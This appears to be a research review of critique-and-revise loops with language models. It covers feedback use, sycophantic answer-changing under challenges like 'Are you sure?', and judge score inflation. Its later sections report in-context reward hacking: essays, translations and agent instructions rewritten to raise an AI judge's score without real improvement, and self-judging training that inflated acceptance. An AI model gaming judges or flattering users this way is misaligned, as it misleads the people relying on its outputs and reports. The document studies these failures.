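Preserving is easier to study when a draft has many parts. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into HTML. In each of seven rounds, the same model then listed errors and rewrote the table. Kim scored every version against a reference table on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both structure and content. The loop had no access to the references.

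Average quality fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on 476 financial tables. Of these, 41.6% got worse and 23.9% got better, and 11.8% lost more than 0.10, which Kim counts as a severe loss. On 272 tables from more varied documents, the average barely changed (+0.002), although 25.7% of the tables got worse and 20.6% got better.

To test whether the comments caused the losses, Kim ran a loop without them, giving the model only the previous version and a general request to improve it. On the 99 financial tables that both loops completed, the average loss was 0.0122 with or without comments. The comments did affect individual tables, where the two loops' results differed by 0.041 on average, but these differences cancelled out. Without comments, 84% of the revisions changed nothing, compared with 54% with them.

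To test preservation on its own, Kim then started from the same first version each time, left out the comments, and added an instruction to keep the existing table unless the picture clearly showed that it needed changing. Severe losses fell from 17 of the 476 financial tables (3.6%) to 4 (0.8%). Among the varied tables they fell from 6 to 2, which could be chance. The instruction made the loop safer but did not improve average quality.

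The instruction to change as little as possible may not protect outputs in an ordinary loop. In a smaller, exploratory comparison on 99 financial tables, the rate of severe loss when the model received comments was 12.1% with the instruction and 11.1% without it. A list of supposed errors prompts changes, which works against the instruction.

The average decline of 0.0122 is less certain than the severe losses, because it did not recur when Kim repeated the loop without comments. Some of the damage might also not bother readers. Kim checked 48 of the critic's claims, and 34 conflicted with the reference table. Of those 34, only four described something that was not in the picture, while 28 were disagreements about convention. In one example, the reference had a section label in an ordinary cell of the first column. The critic flagged this as obscuring the hierarchy, and the reviser turned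 the label into a heading across the full width of the table. The score fell, though some readers might prefer the new version.

The model's own scores did little to reveal these problems. When it judged pairs of financial tables whose measured quality differed by at least 0.05, it gave both tables the same score in 42% of the pairs.

### Acting on good feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether accurate comments solve the problem, as they should if models fail because their critics are unreliable. GPT-4.1 mini did the noticing and describing for the model being tested. It saw the correct answer, and a worked solution where one existed, and explained what was wrong with the model's attempt without revealing the answer. The model had up to ten attempts. The loop stopped as soon as an answer was right, so the experiment did not test preserving.

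Detailed comments helped the models more than being told only that an answer was wrong, just as people tend to gain more from feedback that includes the correct solution. With detailed comments, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, which was 26.7 points higher than with the basic feedback. But all five models levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using every sound comment.

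In *Feedback Friction*, the model o4-mini classified the errors that remained after Claude 3.7 had made ten attempts. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, depending on the test and on whether Claude used extended reasoning. The paper calls this failure "resistance", which suggests unwillingness, but the category also includes cases where a model tries to follow the feedback and makes a mistake, as might easily happen in the multiplication tasks.

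Some of the behaviour looked like repetition. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong. Discarding answers that had already failed raised accuracy, but it stayed below the target. The researchers found no clear link between getting stuck and the model's confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps, and different models got stuck on different questions.

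GPT-4.1 mini sometimes gave poor feedback, which leaves some doubt about the cause. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Haitong Jiang and colleagues removed that doubt by using a program to report every unmet requirement. Success still varied widely between models.

Differences in the first drafts do not explain this variation. When Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B revised the same set of GLM's drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM in 8.3%. The team also tested single revisions, keeping the text fixed and changing only how many words the model was asked to add or remove. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything from cutting 10 words to adding 20.

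Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of requirement, produced an exact copy of an earlier draft at some point. Deleting the earlier drafts and comments from the context helped some models escape this repetition and hindered others. In selected exact-length runs that had begun to repeat, it raised Llama's chance of escaping on the next revision by 42.2 percentage points, but eventual success rose by only 10.8 points, to 21.7%. Most of the new drafts still missed the required length. For Gemma, Qwen and Falcon models on the other kinds of requirement, the effect on the chance of escape ranged from a fall of 60.6 points to a rise of 36.0.

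The strongest models had little trouble acting on exact feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 99.8%, Claude Opus 5 99.0% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 92.8%. For requirements that a simple program can check, the difficulty therefore seems limited to particular models.

### Feedback or extra attempts

Neither experiment fully separates the benefit of comments from the benefit of trying again. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem under three conditions: no comments, comments from the same model, or comments from whichever of 13 models helped it most. The loop always stopped once an answer was right. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts, with the gain over the first attempt in brackets.

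| Task | No comments | Own comments | Best critic's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 43.9 (+20.7) | 48.6 (+24.7) | 60.5 (+36.9) |
| Competitive programming | 52.8 (+17.8) | 57.0 (+23.8) | 68.7 (+35.1) |
| Language puzzles | 12.0 (+7.6) | 12.6 (+9.1) | 21.6 (+17.6) |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 18.2 (+11.6) | 26.9 (+17.1) | 33.2 (+23.1) |

Retrying without comments produced roughly half the gain from using the best critic. A model's own comments added much less than the best critic's on three of the four tasks. The last column somewhat overstates the gain a user could expect, because it uses the critic that turned out best for each model, and a user would have to choose one in advance.

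Cupiał and colleagues also paired every model with every other, as reviser and as critic. The choice of reviser accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in gains, and the choice of critic for 1% to 12%. These shares depend on the mix of models, which ranged from very small to fairly large. A better critic could still help a given reviser considerably. In 29% to 41% of comparisons, the model that solved fewer problems on its first attempt gave more useful comments.

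Weak criticism seems to have been an obstacle on the language puzzles. In a separate test with four Gemma 4 models, telling the critic the correct answer raised the success rate from 19.5% to 46.3%. The critic had instructions not to reveal the answer, so the gain likely came from better comments, though some answers may have leaked. Similar help made much less difference on the other tasks.

### Which step fails in which setting

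The failing step depends on the task, the model and the prompt. On film ratings, models mainly fail to detect errors, since they change good ratings almost as readily as bad ones. On MalAlgoQA, they detect many errors, but the weaker models cannot correct them even when told which answers are wrong. In code review, the danger is false alarms, which matter most when the drafts are already good. A critic asked to be stricter catches more faults but also raises more false alarms.

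When revising tables, and perhaps other documents with many correct parts, models can fail to preserve the correct parts even without a critic, so better comments alone would not prevent these errors. Even when comments are accurate, smaller models often fail to make the repair, while the strongest recent models rarely fail if the requirements are exact. It is less clear how those stronger models handle partly correct comments, which critics without an answer key usually provide.

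## Experiments on praise, blame and pressure, in people and in models

A comment on a draft can praise the writer, criticise the writer or express doubt, and this may change the revision even if it adds nothing about the task. Kluger and DeNisi expected such self-directed cues to hurt people's performance, but they inferred this from comparisons between different studies. Experiments that vary the cue itself are better evidence, and psychologists have run several on people. With language models, researchers have mostly tested a single kind of pressure, a challenge such as "Are you sure?".

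### Praise and skilled performance

In experiments by Baumeister, Hutton and Cairns (1990), people played an Atari game with a difficult target score. After several practice rounds, the experimenter complimented their ability at video games, and their scores fell. Schmidt (1998), in *The influence of feedback interventions on attention to task-motivation and meta-task processes*, describes three possible reasons. The players may have felt anxious about living up to the compliment. They may have relaxed because they thought they had done enough. Or the compliment may have made them think about themselves, which disrupted movements they normally made automatically.

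To test the first possibility, Baumeister and colleagues praised some players' appearance instead. This set no standard of play to live up to, but their scores still fell. To test the second, they compared a task that depends on skill with one that depends on effort. Praise lowered performance on the skill task, but people praised during the effort task kept improving, which is hard to explain if praise makes people relax.

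Disrupted movements are therefore the most likely reason, but this is an inference. Baumeister and colleagues argued that praise produces self-awareness by definition, because it compares a person with a standard. A compliment on someone's appearance might also be embarrassing or distracting. An unexpected remark about the weather would have been a useful control.

Ruth Butler's experiment (1987) more closely resembles the criticism of a draft. Butler gave fifth and sixth graders a task that called for varied ideas, then gave them grades, praise or specific comments on their work. By Schmidt's account, only the pupils who received comments improved, while those who received grades or praise did worse. Comments also produced the most interest in the task, followed by praise and then grades.

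Butler concluded that comments focus pupils on the task, while grades and praise focus them on themselves. However, the comments also gave pupils information they could use, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of attention from the effect of information. To separate the two, a researcher would have to give every pupil the same comments and add praise for only some.

### Good news and bad news

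It is harder to isolate the effect of whether feedback is positive or negative. Matsui, Okada and Inoshita (1983) had people solve arithmetic problems for five minutes, count how many they had done, and continue for another five. People who were behind their goal attempted more problems in the second period, while those who were ahead kept the same pace. Learning that they were behind may have motivated the first group, but the experimenters did not assign people to these groups at random, and someone who starts unusually slowly will probably speed up anyway.

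Bandura and Cervone (1986) avoided this problem by choosing the feedback in advance. People who believed they were further below the standard felt more dissatisfied, and those who were more dissatisfied generally tried harder. But when the feedback weakened people's belief in their own ability, some kept up their effort while others doubted themselves and tried less.

The style of the feedback matters too. In Jing Zhou's (1998) experiment on creative work, people did best after positive feedback in an informative style and worst after negative feedback in a controlling style, which stresses what someone else demands. Schmidt points out that this result is hard to reconcile with a later version of the theory, in which negative feedback should increase people's focus on the task.

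Kluger and DeNisi later suggested that the effect of feedback also depends on the kind of goal. According to Schmidt, they argued that people never fully reach an ideal and so keep working towards it after positive feedback, whereas people who are meeting an obligation may ease off once they have met it. If so, positive feedback could raise effort on one task and lower it on another, and an average across both would show almost no effect.

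### A direct test of the attention theory

Schmidt tried to measure what Kluger and DeNisi had only inferred. In an experiment at Virginia Tech, 144 students typed three passages from a pamphlet about the dangers of lawn chemicals. After each of the first two passages, some students saw their speed and number of errors on the computer. The experimenter also praised some students, discouraged others and said nothing to the rest. These remarks were scripted and didn't depend on how well the student had typed, so a slow typist might hear that the scores were "pretty high" and a fast one that they were "a little low".

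The theory predicts that the figures on the screen will help, because they direct attention to the task, and that both praise and discouraging remarks will do harm, because they direct attention to the self. On average, neither the figures nor the remarks had a clear effect on speed or errors. But the effects on speed depended on how fast the students typed at the start. Fast typists did better with the figures and worse with praise, as predicted, but discouraging remarks made little difference to them. Slow typists did worse with the figures and best with praise.

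These differences were small. A statistical model using students' initial speed and whether they saw the figures explained 76.8% of the variation in speed on the second passage. Allowing the effect of the figures to depend on initial speed raised this to 77.8%. Praise affected fast and slow typists differently only on the third passage. The results fit Baumeister and colleagues' distinction between skill and effort at least as well as the general theory, since fast typing is largely automatic and a slow typist may gain more from trying harder.

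After the last passage, the students answered questions about what they had been thinking about. Concern about other people's opinions was highest among those who saw their figures and heard a discouraging remark, averaging 2.22, compared with 1.40 for those who saw their figures and heard praise and 0.79 for those who only saw their figures. So remarks from a person seemed to draw the students' attention to themselves.

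The link between self-concern and performance was much weaker. Praise slowed the fast typists, but discouraging remarks hardly did, even though they caused the most concern. Students who saw the figures also reported less focus on the task than students who did not, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The measures were too poor to settle the question. Schmidt used only two questions for each kind of attention, and the answers within each pair agreed only weakly. The students also had to recall their thoughts after they finished typing. And because a computer gave all the figures and a person made all the remarks, the source of the feedback may have mattered as much as its content.

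### "Are you sure?"

In 2023, two groups of researchers tested how models respond when a user questions their answers. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, had ten models answer questions from seven tasks, such as recognising logical fallacies, and then challenged every answer, right or wrong. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed an average of 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points. The models are long out of date, but the comparison between challenges is still useful:

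| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
| A user with a doctorate in linguistics disagrees | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 |
| The user's teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

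Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the changes were not arbitrary. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But about 88% of its answers were right at the start, so for every 100 questions it changed roughly nine right answers and between three and four wrong ones. Its accuracy would have fallen even if every wrong answer it changed had become right.

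Laban and colleagues conclude that claims of authority are effective, but their figures only partly support this. The models changed more answers after plain disagreement than after the same disagreement from someone with a doctorate in linguistics, which may not count for much on questions about science or law.

An apology is also a poor sign of whether a model will change its answer. Claude 2 apologised in 13.5% of conversations but changed 56.5% of its answers.

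In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) challenged five AI assistants' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one example, a model correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants sometimes abandoned right answers even after stating high confidence in them.

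Sharma and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy, seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a mistaken user. It can affect critics as well as revisers. When the assistants commented on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, their comments were more favourable if the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and less favourable if the user claimed to dislike it. In a critique-and-revise loop, a prompt that reveals the writer's hopes for the draft could therefore change the criticism.

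### Telling correction from yielding

A model that changes its answer after a challenge may be correcting a mistake or merely giving in. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets us distinguish the two by measuring changes on 3,270 yes-or-no questions, where every change either corrects a wrong answer or corrupts a right one. The table shows the corruption rate, then the correction rate, both in percent. The correction rates in the last two columns are approximate, calculated from the reported accuracies using the identity for corrected and corrupted answers.

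| Model | "Are you sure?" | "You are wrong." | User proposes the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 13 / 41 | 24 / 54 | 13 / 39 |
| GPT-4o | 11 / 29 | 5 / 20 | 5 / 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34 / 52 | 24 / 34 | 26 / 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 / 23 | 11 / 29 | 17 / 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 / 60 | 27 / 48 | 50 / 70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 / 68 | 67 / 75 | 94 / 98 |

Accuracy fell in all 18 cases, but the models behaved very differently. When the user proposed the other answer, Llama 3.1 8B almost always adopted it, whether its own answer was right or wrong. GPT-4o rarely did, and it was about three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. Counting only changed answers would make both models appear to yield to some degree.

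The blunter challenge, "You are wrong", turned fewer of GPT-4o's and GPT-3.5's right answers into wrong ones than "Are you sure?" did, but more of o1-preview's. This is only indirect evidence about tone, because the two challenges also make different claims. None of these experiments added praise, politeness or hostility while keeping the criticism the same, so they do not test the behavioural version of feedback intervention theory.

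When Zhang and colleagues challenged GPT-3.5 for ten rounds, it changed 81.3% of its answers more than six times. They also decoded a provisional answer from each layer of Llama models. Asking "Are you sure?" increased the average frequency with which these provisional answers switched from 8.3% in the first response to 14.1%.

Llama 3 8B's provisional answers changed in a similar way after "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong". The two challenges also turned nearly the same share of its correct answers into wrong ones, 58.2% and 58.4%. A question that seems neutral to a person may therefore have the same effect on a model as a denial. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reports that self-correction works if the prompt is unbiased and the model's output contains no random variation. To meet the first condition, researchers may need to test whether a prompt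 is unbiased for each model.

Newer models may be less likely to change their answers. Zhang and colleagues tried a few questions on an updated GPT-4o after OpenAI had begun to address sycophancy, and it seemed more likely to stick to its answers. They noticed that it could resist changing revised answers as well as original ones.

### Advice of known reliability

It can be reasonable to change an answer when someone disagrees, depending on how reliable that person is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. Each model then received advice that supposedly came from another model, along with that model's accuracy, and gave a final answer. The researchers had invented the adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy.

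They measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the two options, not from what it wrote about its confidence. This matters because *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to commit to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right.

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability p of being right, and an adviser with accuracy a chooses the other option. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model's answer is right becomes:

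p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

If p is 80% and a is 70%, this is 0.24/0.38, or about 63%. The model should become less confident but keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, switched answers much too readily when its first answer was hidden. The table compares two confidence thresholds: the one below which an ideal reasoner would switch, and the one below which Gemma switched more than half the time.

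| Adviser's accuracy | Ideal reasoner | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row, the adviser is right half the time, which is no better than guessing between the two options. Gemma still usually abandoned answers it had been 70% confident in. Overall, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it by about the right amount.

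Gemma was less likely to change its first answer when it could see that answer. Given opposing advice, it changed 85.0% of its answers when the first answer was hidden, but only 39.2% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the adviser's choice was blanked out, Gemma never changed its answer, and its confidence rose even though it had no new information. Kumaran and colleagues found the same tendency to keep a visible answer in other models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview.

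Gemma's tendency to keep a visible answer disappeared when the researchers attributed that answer to a different model. Gemma then changed its answer about equally often whether the answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). Simple copying doesn't explain the original effect. When the researchers replaced Gemma's answer with a wrong one in an easy task on even and odd numbers, Gemma changed it in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when shown its real answer.

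In a critique-and-revise loop, the reviser usually sees its draft, so both tendencies can apply. In this experiment they partly cancelled out. When Gemma saw its own answer and received opposing advice, its final confidence was on average only 0.09 higher than an ideal reasoner's, though larger errors in both directions may have averaged out. The questions also had short factual answers, and the balance might shift either way when a model revises an essay.

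### What attention to the self could mean for a model

A language model's attention mechanism uses numerical weights that add up to one in each calculation, so a new sentence takes some weight from the rest of the text. The amount may be tiny, and this happens with helpful hints as well as insults. This is different from the limited mental resource that feedback intervention theory calls attention, and a large weight on the words "you are wrong" would not show concern about self-esteem.

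"Attention to the self" could still have a narrower, testable meaning for a model, namely that it treats a draft differently when the context identifies the draft as its own. Kumaran and colleagues found such a difference, but identifying the answer as Gemma's own made Gemma keep it, whereas in the human theory attention to the self interferes with the work. The result is closer to the finding in *Self-Correction Bench* that models often overlook errors in their own output that they can correct in someone else's.

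Kumaran and colleagues compare the effect to people's tendency to favour options they have already chosen, and attribute it to a drive for self-consistency. The comparison describes the behaviour well, but "drive" implies a motive, which they did not measure. A model might behave this way because it learned from human conversations that speakers usually stand by what they have just said, and that other people have less reason to defend it.

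Zhang and colleagues also use psychological terms for failures on longer tasks. In a simulated household, a model had to put two pillows on a sofa and succeeded by carrying them one at a time. On its second attempt, it failed because it tried to pick up both at once, which the simulation did not allow. Zhang and colleagues call this perfectionism, but a simpler description is that the model replaced a working plan with a supposedly more efficient one.

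### Three explanations for changed answers

One explanation, displacement, is that the model gives too much weight to the challenge and too little to the question. Zhang and colleagues measured the influence of each part of the conversation by removing it and checking how the probability of the final answer changed. The challenge was usually the most influential part when the model changed a right answer to a wrong one, while the original question had more influence when the model kept its right answer.

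Repeating the question after the challenge lowered GPT-4o's corruption rate from 11.3% to 6.0%, while its correction rate stayed close to 29%, so its revisions became more selective. GPT-3.5's corruption rate fell from 34.0% to 23.1%, but its correction rate also fell, from 52% to about 40%, so it may simply have changed fewer answers. Repeating the question may also have prompted a fresh attempt, so the improvement does not prove that the challenge had displaced the question.

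If displacement were the whole explanation, neutral text of similar length would do similar harm. Kumaran and colleagues came close to testing this. In one condition, Gemma received the usual message about another model and its accuracy, without that model's answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its final confidence was almost exactly what it should have been. A message about a critic was therefore not enough to disrupt Gemma's judgement on these short questions. The result might differ on longer tasks, where a model has more to keep track of.

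Training that rewards agreement may be another explanation. Developers often train assistants to produce responses that people prefer, and Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of responses used for such training. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. But people also preferred truthful responses, and no single feature changed the chance that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points. When the researchers selected responses that scored highly on a model of human preferences, or trained a model to produce them, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

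The clearest test would be to challenge the same model before and after preference training. Laban and colleagues found that accuracy fell both in models trained with human preferences and in models trained without them, but those models differed in many other ways. Kumaran and colleagues suggest studying models without this training. They doubt that sycophancy is the full explanation, because a sycophantic model should overweight support as well as opposition, and Gemma overweighted only opposition. This argument is not decisive, because training could teach a model to give way when someone objects without making it more confident when someone agrees.

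A challenge can also be reasonable evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are right, and users object to half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. They object to ten wrong answers and eight right ones, so an answer they object to is more likely wrong than right. Children seem to make a similar judgement. Laban and colleagues cite research in which children's decisions to change an answer after a neutral question depended on how knowledgeable the questioner seemed.

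Experimenters usually challenge every answer, so a challenge is no evidence that the answer is wrong. The model cannot know this unless it is told in the prompt. Many critique-and-revise loops have the same flaw because they ask for problems with every draft. Part of the measured damage may therefore come from the model treating a challenge as a sign of error, which would make sense in ordinary conversation.

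To test this, a researcher could tell the model that the challenge follows every answer and see whether it stops reacting. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar prompt, which asked the model to assume its answer could be correct or incorrect and to report any serious problems. Accuracy still fell for every model they tested, by 2.2 points for GPT-4o and 13.6 for DeepSeek-R1. But asking the model to report serious problems may have suggested that there were some.

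Kumaran and colleagues provide stronger evidence that models overreact. Gemma changed its answer more often when the adviser was more accurate and when its own confidence was lower, which is reasonable. But it also gave up answers on the advice of a model described to it as no better than chance. The value of the advice as evidence can explain the direction of these changes but not their size.

None of these experiments combines all the conditions needed to separate the three explanations. One that did would use the same right and wrong drafts, with the same comments on them, in every version. Some versions would add a neutral remark, praise or an insult of equal length, and others would state how often the critic was right. If every addition did equal harm, displacement would be the most likely cause. If only disagreement did harm, and did much more after preference training, that would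 point to the training. If the harm disappeared once the model was told that the critic objected to everything, that would mean the model had been treating the objection as evidence.

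## Loops whose results were also judged independently

Essays, translations and patents have no answer key, so a loop that revises them usually relies on a judge's score. The loop may use the score to choose which version to keep, what to revise next and when to stop. To find out whether a higher score means a better text, researchers need a measure that the loop doesn't use, such as human ratings or separate tests.

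### Quality plus error

A judge's score, S, is the text's real quality, Q, plus the judge's error, E:

S = Q + E

Any change in the score is the change in quality plus the change in the judge's error. A judge that gives every draft two points too many can still guide a loop correctly, because its error stays the same. The danger is an error that revision can increase, such as extra points for grand vocabulary. Revisers often accept comments whether or not the comments are right, so a judge's mistaken preferences can easily end up in the text.

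Suppose a draft has a quality of 5 out of 10 and the judge scores it correctly. Over five rounds, repairs add 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 points of quality, because the obvious faults are fixed first. Each round also adds ornament, which raises the judge's error by 0.6 and lowers quality by 0.2.

| Round | Quality | Judge's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
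| 2 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 8.8 |

The score rises in every round, but quality peaks after two or three rounds. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version would return the last version, which is no better than the first revision.

Error can also grow through selection alone. If a loop writes several revisions and keeps the one with the highest score, the winner will often be one that the judge happened to overrate. Let q be the standard deviation of quality among the revisions and e the standard deviation of the judge's error. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves, the expected share of the winner's lead that is real is:

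real share = q²/(q² + e²)

Early on, the revisions may differ a lot in quality. If q is twice e, 80% of the lead is real. Once the main faults are gone, the differences shrink, and if q is half of e, only 20% is real. Under these assumptions, quality still rises a little. It falls only if the features that raise the score make the text worse, as the ornament does in the table.

Loops need not follow this pattern. A judge that can check the work reliably makes few errors for the loop to exploit, and a loop that stops early may fix only real problems.

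### In-context reward hacking in essays

Reward hacking means raising a measured reward without achieving what the measure is supposed to represent. Researchers mostly knew it from training, where a model's parameters change. Jane Pan and colleagues showed that it can also happen within a conversation, without retraining, and called this in-context reward hacking.

The experiment used 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as both writer and judge for five rounds. The judge scored grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style from 1 to 10, and gave an overall score. The writer and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds. Each essay went through all four combinations, which produced 92 revision histories per model. Three people with backgrounds in the humanities then rated each version with the same rubric, and no rater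 saw two versions from the same history.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation was the only item on which both sets of scores kept rising. On the others, human scores levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few. This fits the model above, since grammatical mistakes are easy to recognise and an essay contains a limited number of them.

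One of these essays was by a student who had led a school speaking team. The loop changed "I felt a shadow enveloping me" to "an overwhelming sense of disappointment lingered within me". The judge asked for deeper reflection, the second revision added a passage on "the importance of building trust and inspiring others", and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The third revision left the essay unchanged, but the judge lowered its score for detail from 9 to 7, so the scores were noisy as well as inflated. The fourth revision removed the student's closing aside about finishing in the top three.

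Jane Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay without its history. These scores stayed close to the human ones. The same model scored the same essays higher when its context included the earlier drafts and comments, so the inflation did not come from the text alone.

The judge's scores were clearly inflated relative to the human ones when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and more so with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. Jane Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. Seeing that the writer followed its advice might also bias the judge toward higher scores, but that would not explain why the gap shrank when the judge saw three rounds and the writer saw one. Each combination had only 23 histories, so a gap that is not significant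 could still be real.

GPT-4's scores were inflated too, but the human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds. Stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though two models, both long out of date, are too few to show a trend. The experiment also had no loop without a judge. Text can drift when a model rewrites it repeatedly, even if nobody scores it, so the judge may not have caused all of the decline with GPT-3.5.

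In a separate 2024 study by Alexander Pan and others, tweets became more toxic as a loop revised them for engagement. The study used simulated readers, so it did not measure harm to real people. This problem differs from the one with the essays because the judge may have been right about engagement. A more accurate judge of engagement would not have prevented the toxicity, but a separate measure of toxicity could have revealed it.

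### Models that overrate their own translations

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) estimated the judge's error directly. Six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, then scored and refined their own translations for ten rounds. A refinement replaced the previous version only if the model scored it higher. Xu and colleagues estimated real quality with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference translation. GPT-4 and Gemini gave their translations higher and higher scores, but their BLEURT scores did not improve.

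In one example, the original sentence described mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 reversed the meaning and wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed it. Two refinements kept this mistake and made small wording changes, such as replacing "he added" with "he clarified" and then "he elaborated". On a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect, a human rater gave the three versions −11, −12 and −11. GPT-4 gave them −11, −10 and 0.

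For the human check, one graduate student rated 50 Yoruba examples from before the first round and after the tenth. GPT-4's average error rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. GPT-3.5's rose only from 19.6 to 21.9, but on a 25-point scale it could not rise much further. The student's ratings showed no measurable improvement in quality. By another automatic measure, the translations became more fluent and easier to understand, though not more accurate.

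Choosing among several outputs had a similar effect without any refinement. Llama 2 7B overrated its translation by 8.8 points on average when it wrote only one, and by 20.9 points when it wrote 32 and chose the one it scored highest.

A model that gives its own writing inflated scores might overrate all writing. To test for this, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase translations from a separate system. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations. Quality tended to fall after paraphrasing, but the models rated the new versions as improvements. This suggests that they favor their own style, although smoother English may also have made the errors harder to notice.

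Accurate feedback improved the output. A program with access to the reference translation gave GPT-4 the location, type and severity of its errors, but not the corrections. With this oracle feedback, the human score for the sentence about mice rose from −11 to −2 and then −1. GPT-4 could fix the translation, but it had not identified the mistake when it criticized its own work.

### Gamed judges and known answers

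On tasks with known answers, researchers can measure a judge's error exactly. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on the ones it accepted. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. This reward hacking happened through training, not in context. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's scores did not become more inflated, so rewarding the judge's approval had caused the inflation.

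Let a be the share of answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. Then:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am

Because f cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for a judge to accept. The table shows how this worked out for Qwen3-4B:

| Task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) |
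|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, without written reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Variants of school mathematics, with written reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Questions that test common misconceptions | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

The 73.5-point gap in the first row is not typical of school mathematics, because Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning in writing. With Gemma 3 12B, the inflation appeared in only three of five training runs.

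Another of Zhou's experiments involved no training and is closer to an ordinary loop. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem and chose the one it judged best. Choosing from 16 programs instead of using a single one widened the gap between the judge's approval and the hidden test results from 20 to 59 points. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

Requiring three judges from different model families to agree did not solve the problem. After the training on mathematics, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. In the essay experiment, GPT-3.5's scores stayed close to human ones when it read each essay without its history. But models that had played no part in producing the wrong answers in Zhou's study also accepted them. A fresh judge can therefore remove errors that come from a shared history, but not errors that other judges also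 make about the text.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from commercial use. A loop revised the instructions of an agent that checked contracts, and a judge compared the agent's explanations with reference explanations. Because the judge favoured certain keywords, the loop changed the instructions so that every explanation included them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects. Human reviewers had labelled the clauses, so the agent's decisions could be checked separately from its wording. The size of the jump is uncertain because the results come from single runs and the compliance tests had fewer than 20 cases each.

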